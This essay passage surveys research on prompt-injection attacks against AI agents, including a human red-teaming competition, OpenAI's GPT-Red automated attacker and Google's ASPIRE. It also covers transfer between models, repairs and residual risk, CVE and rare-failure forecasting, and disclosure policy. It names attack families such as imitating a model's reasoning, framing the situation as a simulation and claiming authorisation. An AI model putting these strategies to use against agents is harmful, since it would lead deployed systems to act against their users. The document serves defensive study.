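Transfer between scenarios varied more. The DTap lists had a success rate of 53.7 per cent on AgentHazard but only 7.7 per cent on AgentDyn, where the agents' own lists had a rate of 25.0 per cent. Mao and colleagues suggest that some DTap mechanisms depend on a business system that keeps records between steps, which AgentDyn's tasks don't provide in the same way. The AgentDyn lists transferred much better to DTap, with success rates of about 42 per cent on both direct and indirect tasks.

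In the competition, how well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had originally worked on. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and ran each against all 13 models in the competition and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the least resistant, worked on Opus 4.5, though they often worked on other weak models. The resistant models' weaknesses seem to be mostly a subset of the others'.

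Selection explains part of this, because an attack that beats a hard target is likely to be a good one, while good and bad attacks alike work on weak models. Contestants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on others. Many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had beaten. Reruns succeeded 50 per cent of the time or more on the more resistant Claude and GPT models, so a transfer rate of 44 per cent isn't far below the rate for repeating an attack on the same model. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that the second model lacks the weakness.

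Dziemian and colleagues also looked for near-copies, successful attacks that needed only a few changed words to work in at least three scenarios. They found five groups. The largest had 63 attacks that presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own controls, and they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One person wrote all 63, so their similarity isn't evidence that different attackers were converging. The next three groups also had one author each. The fifth group's 19 attacks came from nine of the 464 contestants.

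Reuse of this kind also makes it hard to tell whether contestants were running out of new weaknesses to find. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of slowing. But the organisers removed only exact copies, so contestants could have kept the count rising by rewording old attacks, even if nobody was finding anything new.

By contrast, many attacks written by an early version of OpenAI's automated attacker did not transfer well between models, because it had learned to probe each model for its own weak points. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training the attacker to write prompt injections by rewarding it when an attack succeeds. In this experiment, the researchers trained the early version against nine fixed models, then tested each attack on the models it had not been written for.

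The attacker found this variety because it was trained against several models with different strengths. In earlier experiments with only one model to attack, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks, since training gave it no incentive to look further once it had a reliable method. Adding models reduced this search bias. The repetition in the earlier runs is therefore not evidence that few kinds of attack work.

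### Different attackers, same idea

The clearest example of separate attackers finding the same idea is an attack that imitates a model's own reasoning. It was the human contestants' most successful strategy, and GPT-Red learned it during training. Wallace and colleagues say the attack was "independently novel" when GPT-Red discovered it, and that another research group found it around the same time. These attackers are much less alike than several copies of one model, so this is good evidence that the weakness is easy to find.

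The attackers may not have been fully independent. OpenAI helped design the competition's scenarios and received data on attacks against its own models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that shared knowledge of existing techniques could explain why contestants wrote similar attacks. For indirect attacks, Mao and colleagues also gave examples from the competition to every automated search method they compared. If the automated searches and the contestants favoured similar attacks, those examples would partly explain why.

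Wallace and colleagues also ran a repeated experiment of the kind that could measure how much attackers' findings overlap. They gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 ten data-theft tasks against a Codex agent and ran each attacker three times from independent starts. The two did about equally well on the easier tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress. This resembles the search for ordinary flaws, where different searchers find the same easy ones. However, GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, so the two attackers were closely related.

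The published result gives the number of tasks each attacker completed, with the range over its three runs, but not which tasks each run completed or how. Even a list of completed tasks would not show convergence, because with only ten tasks, two runs that each completed eight would share at least six even if they used completely different attacks. To measure convergence, the researchers would have to compare the attacks themselves.

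Another automated system, from Google, comes with detailed measures of variety. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, describe a program that maps how untrusted content could travel through an agent to a harmful action, then uses the map to choose what to try. They count a vulnerability as unique if it has a new combination of harmful consequence, injection method and place where the attacker's text sits. Two statistics describe how evenly an attacker's finds are spread over categories. If a share *pₖ* of the finds falls in category *k*, and there are *K* categories:

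evenness = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ* / ln *K*

Simpson index = 1 − Σ *pₖ*²

Evenness is 1 when every category has the same number of finds and 0 when all finds fall into one category. The Simpson index is the chance that two finds picked at random belong to different categories. He and colleagues calculated both measures for four attacking models.

| Attacking model | Methods: evenness | Methods: Simpson | Consequences: evenness | Consequences: Simpson |
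|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 luna | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

The four attackers spread their finds over methods in almost the same way, although they were made by three different companies. For each attacker, two finds picked at random used the same method about a third of the time. The attackers differed much more in the consequences of their finds, and those of the smallest Gemini model were concentrated on a few.

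These figures measure the variety within each attacker's list and can't show whether two lists match. Two attackers could have identical scores with no finds in common, or with all the same finds. The similar scores for methods may also come from the program, which gives every attacking model a starting list of methods to choose from.

The conclusion drawn from the ASPIRE results depends on the level of description, as it did in the experiments with bacteria. The most productive attacker found 96 unique vulnerabilities but used only six injection methods. Someone who counted methods would conclude that the attack surface was small and well covered, while someone who counted combinations would find many weaknesses. However, some of the 96 may differ only in where the attacker placed the text, so one repair might remove several of them.

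The number of vulnerabilities found also changed with the search policy. ASPIRE normally divides its effort between looking for new kinds of vulnerability and following up promising ones. When He and colleagues let it only look for new kinds, it found 81 unique vulnerabilities. When it could only follow up ideas from its initial survey of the agent, it found 24, although its attacks succeeded more often (45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 40.0 per cent).

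He and colleagues also tried three other automated attackers on agents running Gemini 3.7 Flash. None succeeded more than 0.7 per cent of the time, while ASPIRE's success rates ranged from 16 to 54 per cent. A defender who used only the other three would have seen consistent results suggesting that the agents were nearly secure. The comparison is uneven, because the other attackers had to achieve fixed goals during fixed tasks, whereas ASPIRE chose its own harmful outcomes and wrote the user's harmless request. But real attackers can choose their goals too, so three failures on fixed tasks are weak evidence of safety.

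### What repairs leave behind

If attackers keep finding the same families, repairing the condition behind each family could stop many attacks at once. Mao and colleagues tested this on AgentHazard, which contains seven of the eight families. For claimed authorisation, their patch required the system operator's permission before any privileged change. For harm split across steps, it compared the combined effect of the agent's actions with what the task allowed.

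They then replayed the same attacks on the patched agents. On average, a patch reduced the success rate of the attack family it targeted by 36 percentage points. The reductions ranged from about 21 points for outcome manipulation to about 53 for routine-context pretexts, though some families had very few attacks. All the patches together reduced the overall success rate from about 76 to 35 per cent. The best general defence, a separate model that screened incoming messages, left it at about 49 per cent.

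The result supports the idea that the families reflect real causes, since a patch aimed at a cause worked better than general screening. But replaying old attacks measures only protection against those attacks. Mao and colleagues did not rerun the whole search on the patched agents, which would have been a fuller test, like the one with the bacterium *P. fluorescens*. A third of the old attacks still worked, so an attacker would not have needed a new attack.

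OpenAI's results suggest that the two kinds of test can give very different scores. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In one set of tests, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 per cent of attacks that imitated its reasoning, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in their set from the human competition, but that perfect score overstated how well it would cope with unfamiliar attacks. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the competition's scenarios, slightly under 4 per cent succeeded. On strong attacks, datasets and whole domains that the researchers had kept out of its training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50 to 89 per cent.

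He et al. did search again with defences in place, running ASPIRE against agents with each of three existing defences against prompt injection in turn. It found 78, 84 and 89 unique vulnerabilities, compared with 96 without a defence, and all six methods still worked. These defences were general, unlike Mao's patches, so the two results don't conflict. He et al. report only the totals, so it's unclear whether ASPIRE found the same vulnerabilities again or found new ones in place of those the defences blocked.

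GPT-Red's training comes closer to answering that question, because attacker and defender learned at the same time. Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker find a strategy, succeed less often as the defender learned to resist it, and then move on to another. Simple attempts to override the system's instructions appeared early, and imitations of the model's reasoning appeared later. Early runs of this attacker would have found the same simple attacks, even though the later attacks were also possible. However, the attacker was also becoming more skilled, so some of the later attacks may have appeared because it had become able to write them, not because the defender had blocked the simpler ones.

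## Can the next weaknesses be forecast before they are found?

Predicting GPT-Red's later attacks from its early ones would have failed, because GPT-Red switched to different attacks once the defender had learned to resist the early ones. Similarly, agreement among past searches only supports a hypothesis about what the next search will find. To test it, a forecaster has to write down a prediction, wait for new discoveries and compare the two. Hardly anyone has done this for the weaknesses of AI agents. But people have forecast how many software flaws the world will disclose in a year, which known flaws attackers will use, and how badly a language model will behave once millions of people use it.

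### How many flaws a year will bring

Most counts of disclosed flaws come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives each flaw a number. A forecaster fits a curve to past counts and extends it. One common method, exponential smoothing, gives recent counts more weight than older ones. The curve doesn't directly include information about the software or the people searching it for flaws, though the counts reflect those people's working hours. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, found that 42.8 per cent of the records from January to April appeared on a Tuesday or Wednesday, and 8.1 per cent at weekends.

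On 11 February, FIRST (2026), an international association of security teams, published a median forecast of 59,427 new records for the year. Its 90 per cent interval ran from 30,012 to 117,673, or from a fall of roughly 40 per cent to a rise of roughly 140 per cent. FIRST's yearly forecast for 2025 had an average error of only 7.48 per cent, but the count passed the forecast's upper limit on 31 December, as Computer Weekly reports. FIRST then switched to a method that leaves more room for high counts than for low ones.

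According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 records by 13 November 2026. That was 69 per cent above FIRST's median, with seven weeks of the year left. The count was still inside FIRST's interval, but the full-year total would stay there only if fewer than about 360 records a day appeared for the rest of the year. The public tracker Zero Day Clock had counted 57,883 in the first eight months, so more than 500 a day must have appeared between then and 13 November. At that pace, the total would pass FIRST's upper limit before the end of December.

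Different trackers give different totals:

| Period | Lower count | Higher count |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4,283 (Gamblin) | 5,045 (Google) |
| All of 2025 | 48,150 (CVE.ICU) | 49,972 (FIRST) |
| 2026 to mid-November | 97,664 (CVE.ICU) | 100,222 (VulnCheck) |

Some of the gap probably comes from the choice of date. Gamblin uses the day a record entered the catalogue, which can be long after someone disclosed the flaw. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that past monthly counts also change as people amend the records. These differences hardly affect the growth rate. In both CVE.ICU's figures and the pair of higher counts, the 2026 count had reached double the 2025 total by mid-November. The result is slightly less than double only if the lower count for 2026 is compared with the higher one for 2025.

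A more serious problem is that some records do not describe security flaws. The Linux kernel team published the third-highest number of records in 2025, and it assigns numbers to ordinary bugs because "any bug could be a security bug" (jericho.blog, 2026). Changing such a policy can raise or lower the total even if no one finds more flaws.

### When the search changes

FIRST's median forecast did well early in the year. Gamblin compared the count with a lower forecast of 43,757 records for the year and found that the 20,293 records from January to April were 46 per cent above the forecast for those months. If FIRST's median had followed the same monthly pattern, it would have implied about 18,800 records by the end of April, and the actual count would have been only 8 per cent higher.

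Gamblin attributed nearly all of the early excess to record-keeping. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, was assigning CVE numbers to flaws it had previously listed only under its own identifiers. Its records rose from 785 in the first four months of 2025 to 4,313 in the same months of 2026. Records from VulnCheck, which assigns numbers to flaws that no other organisation has claimed, rose from 26 to 837.

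Gamblin then refitted the model to data up to the end of April and projected 65,632 for the year, including 22,084 for May to August. Subtracting Gamblin's count for the first four months from Zero Day Clock's count for the first eight leaves 37,590 for May to August. That is 70 per cent above the new forecast, even though the data behind that forecast included the early surge. DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* reports that the year's count passed another forecast, of 66,000, in September.

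By then, people had changed how they searched for vulnerabilities. Cornelißen reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching accounted for most of what the company was seeing. This is one expert's judgement, and it is hard to check because most records don't say how the finder worked. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 of the year's records, about half a per cent. Epoch AI adds that some of the increase may reflect greater interest in hunting for bugs. Microsoft's advisories increased abruptly, from an average of about 100 a month before June to 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to figures from Cisco's security unit, Talos, reported in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026).

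A new search method makes past rates a poor basis for forecasts. Suppose the old tools find 100 of the new flaws that programmers introduce each month. A new tool can find 150 of them, plus a backlog of 6,000 older flaws that the old tools missed. If it works through the backlog in six months, the monthly count will jump from 100 to 1,150 and then fall to 150. A forecast made before the jump will be far too low, and one made during it will be far too high.

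Talos expects the real surge to level off in this way once AI has worked through the old code. That may well happen for any one tool, but a new tool could uncover another backlog of flaws. GPT-6 sol, for example, found 58 flaws in the SecPRBench test that GPT-5.6 sol had missed. A forecaster would therefore need to know when new tools will arrive and how many flaws they will find, and neither can be worked out from past counts.

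### Which known flaws attackers will use

Talos found that published flaws rose by 105 per cent from a year earlier, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by only 37 per cent. A forecast based on attackers exploiting a constant share of published flaws would have been far too high. VulnCheck, however, used its own, larger list and found that the share was stable at about 1.4 per cent.

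These lists measure different things. VulnCheck's list had 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November, whereas Google's threat intelligence researchers counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because part of the growth in published flaws came from more organisations gaining the right to issue identifiers for them.

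The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST maintains, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given published software flaw in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model trained on records of past attack attempts calculates this from information such as the flaw's description, the maker of the software, and whether working attack code is public. FIRST updates the scores daily.

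If the scores are accurate, then within the month attackers will try to exploit about 30 of every 10,000 flaws with a score of 0.3 per cent. Security teams usually need a shorter list, so they pick a threshold and look first at the flaws above it. The threshold's usefulness depends on its coverage, the share of exploited flaws that are above it, and its efficiency, the share of flaws above it that attackers exploit.

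Because exploitation is rare, a score that catches most exploited flaws tends to flag many others too. Suppose attackers exploit 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, and a score flags 80 per cent of those along with 5 per cent of the rest. It will flag 1,120 exploited flaws and 4,930 others, so its efficiency, the share of flagged flaws that are exploited, will be under 19 per cent. A defender who follows the score will still have only about 6,000 flaws to examine instead of 100,000.

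Gamblin used EPSS to judge how much extra work the early surge would create. Gamblin counted a flaw as needing prompt action if it was on the government's list of exploited flaws or had an EPSS score above 10 per cent. By that standard, only 0.6 per cent of GitHub's expected records for the rest of the year would need prompt action. Gamblin took the scores as a measure of danger and did not compare them with later attacks, so this was not a test of EPSS.

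The time available for such forecasts is also shrinking. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The security company CrowdStrike found that where someone had published a working demonstration of an attack, 88 per cent of attacks began within 48 hours. A score that rises only after the demonstration appears may therefore leave defenders a day or two to respond.

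EPSS also can't score a flaw that has no entry in the catalogue, so it could not have warned anyone about the MONAI Label flaw before attackers' agents found it. Defenders can use EPSS to prioritize known flaws, but not to forecast which ones will be discovered next.

### The worst response in a million

Forecasting unseen failures is more feasible for language models, because a model can come close to failing. A check is either present or missing, but a model that refuses a harmful request may still have a small chance of complying if someone asks again. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these small chances to estimate how a model will behave on far more prompts than anyone has tested.

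They start by estimating, for each test prompt, the probability *p* that the model gives a particular harmful output. They convert it to a score that is easier to extrapolate:

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

Higher scores mean greater risk. Extreme value theory, the mathematics that Orr used for rare beneficial mutations, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If *S* is the share of prompts that score above *s*, then for high values of *s*:

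ln *S* ≈ *a* × *s* + *b*

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment with *n* prompts, the riskiest prompt should be about one in *n*, so they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score:

forecast score = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

In practice, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The number of zeros has fallen from six to four, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third, the forecast is:

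| Number of prompts | Chance of harm from the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

A test with 1,000 prompts and one response to each would probably show no failures, but the forecast would predict failures at larger scale.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. Across four Claude models, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The main method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent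 of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time.

If the average error and the 72 per cent refer to the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts based on larger tests were more accurate. When 900 prompts were used to forecast results for 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so a large relative error could make little practical difference.

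The researchers also used their forecasts to choose which of two AI models should write attack prompts on a fixed budget. They chose the better model 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always making the more common choice. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later found a case where the method consistently fails. They applied it to prompts from real users that had been marked as toxic, and counted a reply as harmful if it began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tested.

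They show that this will happen when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32 per cent of the prompts came from a much more effective type of attack. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87 per cent chance of containing none of these, while a deployment set of 891 has a 94 per cent chance of containing at least one. When the test set contains none, the line describes only the weaker attacks. Jones and colleagues probably avoided much of this problem because they used a single instruction to generate all their prompts for a given substance, which made the prompts more alike than those of real users.

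Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecasting method can succeed if a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones. They therefore train the model to fail more predictably. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60, and the models also became safer. They tested the trained models only on new examples of the kinds of task used in training, so an attacker with a new idea could still defeat the forecast.

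Small changes in wording can matter nearly as much as new ideas. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to estimate small probabilities of harm with less compute. The method samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then corrects for how much likelier that version is than the original to give each response. When another model reworded harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, the chance of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

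Angell and colleagues could still predict the highest risk among prompts they had held back. They made 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, used 30 per cent of the prompts for the forecast and tested it on the rest. This was a fairly easy test, because the held-back set was little more than twice as large as the other and nearly every request had rewordings in both. The result shows that the method can handle new wordings of familiar requests, but not whether it can handle unfamiliar requests.

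### Why influenza forecasts can work

Influenza viruses keep mutating, so vaccine makers need a forecast of which strains will spread. The World Health Organization recommends vaccine strains twice a year, in February for the northern hemisphere's next winter and in September for the southern hemisphere's. Manufacturers need about six months to produce the vaccine.

Next winter's viruses will mostly be descendants of ones already circulating, so forecasters don't have to predict the exact mutations that will arise. They can look for variants that are becoming more common and that existing immunity stops poorly. Laboratories around the world supply the data by collecting viruses from patients, reading their genes and testing whether antibodies against older strains still recognise them. Like EPSS, the forecasters choose among known candidates using constant new observations.

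The forecast becomes less reliable the further ahead it extends, even if the candidates are right. Suppose a variant makes up 10 per cent of infections, and its ratio to all other variants is expected to double each month. Its forecast share is 18 per cent after one month and 88 per cent after six. If the ratio actually grows by a factor of 1.5 each month, the true shares are 14 and 56 per cent, so the error grows from 4 percentage points to 32.

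Influenza forecasts also fail when a variant spreads widely after forecasters have chosen the strains for the vaccine. This happened in the northern winter of 2014–15, when most H3N2 viruses in the United States no longer matched the vaccine, which gave little protection. In 2009, a pandemic virus came from pigs, not from the human strains that forecasters were comparing.

### When a forecast is likely to hold

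The successful forecasts predicted only more of what the same process had already produced. FIRST's median forecast was close to the actual count until people began to search in new ways. Jones and colleagues tested their fitted line on prompts from the same source as those used to fit it. When Schwarzer and Niekum instead drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

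A forecast also depends on the target staying the same. Attacks that imitated the model's reasoning nearly always worked on GPT-5.1 but seldom on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained to resist them. A forecast for GPT-5.6 based on GPT-5.1's weaknesses would therefore have greatly overstated the danger of these attacks. Software updates and new tools can also add weaknesses that no earlier search could have found.

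Forecasts are more likely to succeed for broad categories than for individual flaws. In the heat experiment with *E. coli*, for example, an observer could have predicted which genes would change in the next population much better than the exact mutations. But a broad forecast can succeed by luck. If eight weakness families are equally common and a forecaster names three of them at random, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one of the next five finds will belong to a named family. To show skill, the forecaster would have to predict how many of the five finds will belong to the named families, and do better than the 1.9 expected by chance.

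Forecasting is easier over a short period because the searchers and the target have less time to change. For an AI deployment, a reasonable forecast might be that the same automated attackers, run again next week on the same version, will mostly find the same families of weaknesses as this week. A new model, a new tool or a different kind of attacker would each be a reason to discard that forecast and collect new results.

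## Should defenders fix first what many attackers find?

If next week's attackers will probably find much the same weaknesses as this week's, it seems natural to fix first the flaws that several people have already reported. ROI AI recommended this on the open-source maintainers' mailing list, in a message sent from a vendor's sales address. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Jacob Bachmeyer rejected most of that message but partly accepted this point. Duplicate reports, Bachmeyer wrote, may indicate "low-hanging fruit", a flaw so easy to find that it is practically public. The next person to find it may just send the maintainers another report, but if that person is hostile, attacks may begin before there is a fix.

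A flaw that many people have found is more likely to be found again than one that only a single person has found. How much defenders should weigh this depends on the number of attackers, the number of rarer flaws and the harm each flaw could do.

### Ten common flaws and a hundred rare ones

Suppose ten searchers have examined the same AI deployment. Five of them found one flaw, and only one found another. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate of the chance that the next searcher will find each of them:

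chance = (number who found it + 1) / (number who searched + 2)

The added numbers keep a small sample from producing a chance of zero or 100 per cent. The estimate is 6/12, or 50 per cent, for the common flaw and 2/12, or about 17 per cent, for the rare one. If *k* more attackers search independently and each has this chance *p* of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

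| Further attackers | Chance that someone finds the common flaw | Chance that someone finds the rare flaw | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 97% | 60% | 1.6 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 97% | 1.03 |

If the two flaws are equally harmful and equally easy to repair, the defender should fix the common one first. The order matters less as the number of attackers grows, because a large enough group will find both. Attackers will still tend to find the common flaw sooner. If one new attacker arrives each month, the average wait is two months for the common flaw and six for the rare one. Duplicates are therefore better evidence of how urgent a repair is than of whether the defender can skip it.

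Suppose the ten searchers found 10 common flaws and 100 rare ones. Five more attackers should find about 10 of the common flaws and 60 of the rare ones, so the rare flaws account for six-sevenths of the expected finds. A team with time for only ten repairs should still fix the common flaws, because attackers are more likely to find each one, but most of the risk would remain.

The figure of 60 is probably too high. Laplace's rule assumes that easy and hard flaws are equally likely, but hard flaws usually outnumber easy ones, and many of the 100 may have been lucky finds. The number of flaws with exactly two finders gives a better estimate. Suppose there were also 20 of these, and we set aside one of the ten searchers at random. On average, that searcher will have found 4 of the 20, and each of those 4 had only one finder among the other nine searchers. In total, about 94 flaws had only one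 finder among the nine, so the tenth searcher had about a 4 per cent chance of finding any given one of them.

At 4 per cent, five further attackers would find nearly 20 of the 100 rare flaws, which is still twice the number of common ones. Repairing all the common flaws would also do little to stop an individual attacker, who needs only one flaw and would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding none of the rare ones. Lind's bacteria likewise found rarer routes after the researchers deleted their three usual pathways.

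Some of the risk comes from flaws that aren't on the repair list. Each of the ten searchers found, on average, ten flaws that nobody else did, so an eleventh should find almost ten that aren't on the list.

These calculations assume that attackers work independently and resemble the original searchers. If all five attackers run the same model and behave like a single searcher, the first row of the table applies, and they will find about 5 of the common flaws and 17 of the rare ones by Laplace's estimate. The common flaws then deserve more priority if the attackers' model tends to find the same flaws as the original searchers. A flaw that a fuzzer, a human auditor and a language model each found is therefore a better candidate for early repair than one that five users of the same model reported.

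### What attackers do with a flaw

A fuller ranking also takes account of what would happen after an attacker found the flaw:

priority = chance that an attacker finds it × chance that the attacker uses it × harm / cost of repair

With five attackers, the first term is 1.6 times as large for the common flaw as for the rare one. A rare flaw that would do twice as much harm, or take half as long to repair, should therefore be fixed first. The second term can differ far more between flaws. OpenSSL's double free had a 0.3 per cent chance of exploitation according to EPSS, while the flaws Gamblin counted as needing prompt action because of their EPSS scores were above 10 per cent, at least 30 times as high.

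VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that a flaw can be easy to find without attracting attackers. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck collected 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI and compared them with the company's list of exploited flaws. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent for all flaws in the first half of 2026. More than 23,000 findings by Anthropic had led to 126 catalogue entries, and attackers were known to have exploited only one of those. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, concludes that defenders can learn very little about actual risk from the volume of findings.

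The two percentages are not quite comparable. The 1.4 per cent is the number of flaws newly listed as exploited divided by the number newly published, but about 30 per cent of the exploited flaws had been public for more than a year. Many of the flaws found with AI are recent, and Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often appears late, so their exploitation rate may rise. Fourteen cases is also a small sample, compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.2 per cent.

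A low rate also doesn't mean that defenders could safely have ignored these flaws. Honest researchers reported many of them, and some users repaired their systems before attackers could act. Garrity also didn't report how many people had found each flaw, so the data can't show whether attackers favour flaws with several finders. Answering that would require comparing the number of attacks on flaws with one finder and flaws with several in the same software.

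Attackers' choices depend heavily on what a system gives them access to and how easily they can reach it. A third of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list were in content management systems, which run public websites. Another 28 were in AI products. Attackers who broke into installations of Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, looked for login credentials, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to reach other machines. A company that runs such a tool may therefore want to fix a flaw that exposes its credentials before one that only crashes the program, even if several researchers have reported the crash.

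### Keeping a common flaw secret

If attackers can find a flaw as easily as the people who reported it, an embargo protects users less but still slows the repair. Bachmeyer therefore suggested that a duplicate report could be a signal to end the embargo and work faster. ROI AI objected that publicity would put maintainers under more time pressure and help attackers.

Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, described the drawbacks of secrecy in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Stanley's projects limit embargoes to 90 days. They were receiving so many reports that accidental leaks had become more common, and developers were using public language models to help fix flaws still under embargo. If the projects published reports on arrival, many more people could help fix the flaws.

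Stanley also relayed three arguments from colleagues for keeping the existing system. The first two are that some AI companies promise business customers that a model won't learn from their prompts, and that new data take about six months to reach a public model in any case. These address the fear that a model will repeat what a maintainer has told it, but not the possibility that somebody else will find the flaw independently. The third argument addresses that possibility. Searching with a language model is slow and expensive, so the claim that others could find the same flaw this way may mean only that they could do so with enough time and money. Stanley decided for now to keep advising colleagues against unnecessary embargoes.

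The Linux kernel went further. On 6 May, Linus Torvalds proposed treating every security bug found by AI as public. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, replied with some reservation that this would help the kernel's security list a lot. The instructions for reporters in the kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tell anyone who used AI to identify a bug to "treat it as public". Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* quotes the reason: several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Reporters should still keep their working demonstrations private and give them to maintainers on request.

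The rule makes sense for the kernel because so many people search it that a second person may soon find even a fairly rare flaw. It would be riskier for a project that few people examine. In Echo's test of three models, 100 of the 121 issues were each found by only one model. Publishing such issues immediately could tell attackers about flaws they would not have found for months. A duplicate report is therefore a better reason to end an embargo than the use of AI to find the flaw.

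A company that runs an AI deployment on its own servers can often avoid this choice by fixing the flaw for every customer before it publishes anything. This is harder with agents that customers install themselves, because some customers will be slow to update.

### Few flaws or many?

Starting with the flaws that many attackers find will do more good if few others remain. Security experts have long disagreed about whether flaws are sparse or plentiful. Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, raised this question in discussing whether the US government should stockpile flaws. If flaws are sparse, every fix helps, and defenders can hope to find and fix most of them. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, so fixing the flaws Americans find won't do much to stop Chinese attacks. Schneier thought that flaws were plentiful but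 that some were easier to find than others, and he recommended fixing almost all those the government discovered.

In a keynote that Kill Screen reproduces, Dan Geer said that repairing one flaw out of six is a clear improvement, but repairing one out of six thousand has no detectable value. He believed that flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all, by offering ten times any competing bid, and then make them public. That would work only if the supply eventually ran low. He added that machine-written code might change his judgement about scarcity, but he didn't know in which direction. Geer's numerical example treats all flaws as equally likely to be exploited, but one repair out of six thousand can still matter if it removes a flaw that most attackers would have found.

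A decade earlier, Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* had looked for evidence that people were depleting the supply of flaws. If they were, discoveries in a given release of a program should slow down as it ages. Rescorla examined releases of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and FreeBSD 4.0, and found no clear slowdown. Another calculation, biased towards showing depletion, still gave flaws a half-life of about two and a half years.

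Rescorla also asked when publishing a flaw and its repair does more good than keeping quiet. Publication helps attackers because many users are slow to install repairs. Keeping quiet carries the risk that an attacker will find the flaw and use it secretly, after which it becomes public anyway. If *p* is the chance of this, publishing reduces the total cost of attacks only if:

*p* × (cost of secret attacks + cost of public attacks) > cost of public attacks

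Suppose secret attacks would do a quarter as much harm as public ones. Publishing a flaw is then worthwhile only if *p*, the chance of rediscovery, is above 80 per cent. In the example with five further attackers, publishing would be worthwhile for the common flaw, which has a 97 per cent chance of rediscovery, but not for the rare one, which has a 60 per cent chance. If a company can repair its deployment for everyone at once, publication does little harm, and even a small chance of rediscovery justifies the repair.

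Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order, which makes rediscovery unlikely when there are many flaws. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open and needed more study. In his paper, Rescorla allows that some flaws may be obvious enough for people to find repeatedly, while a much larger number remain almost untouched.

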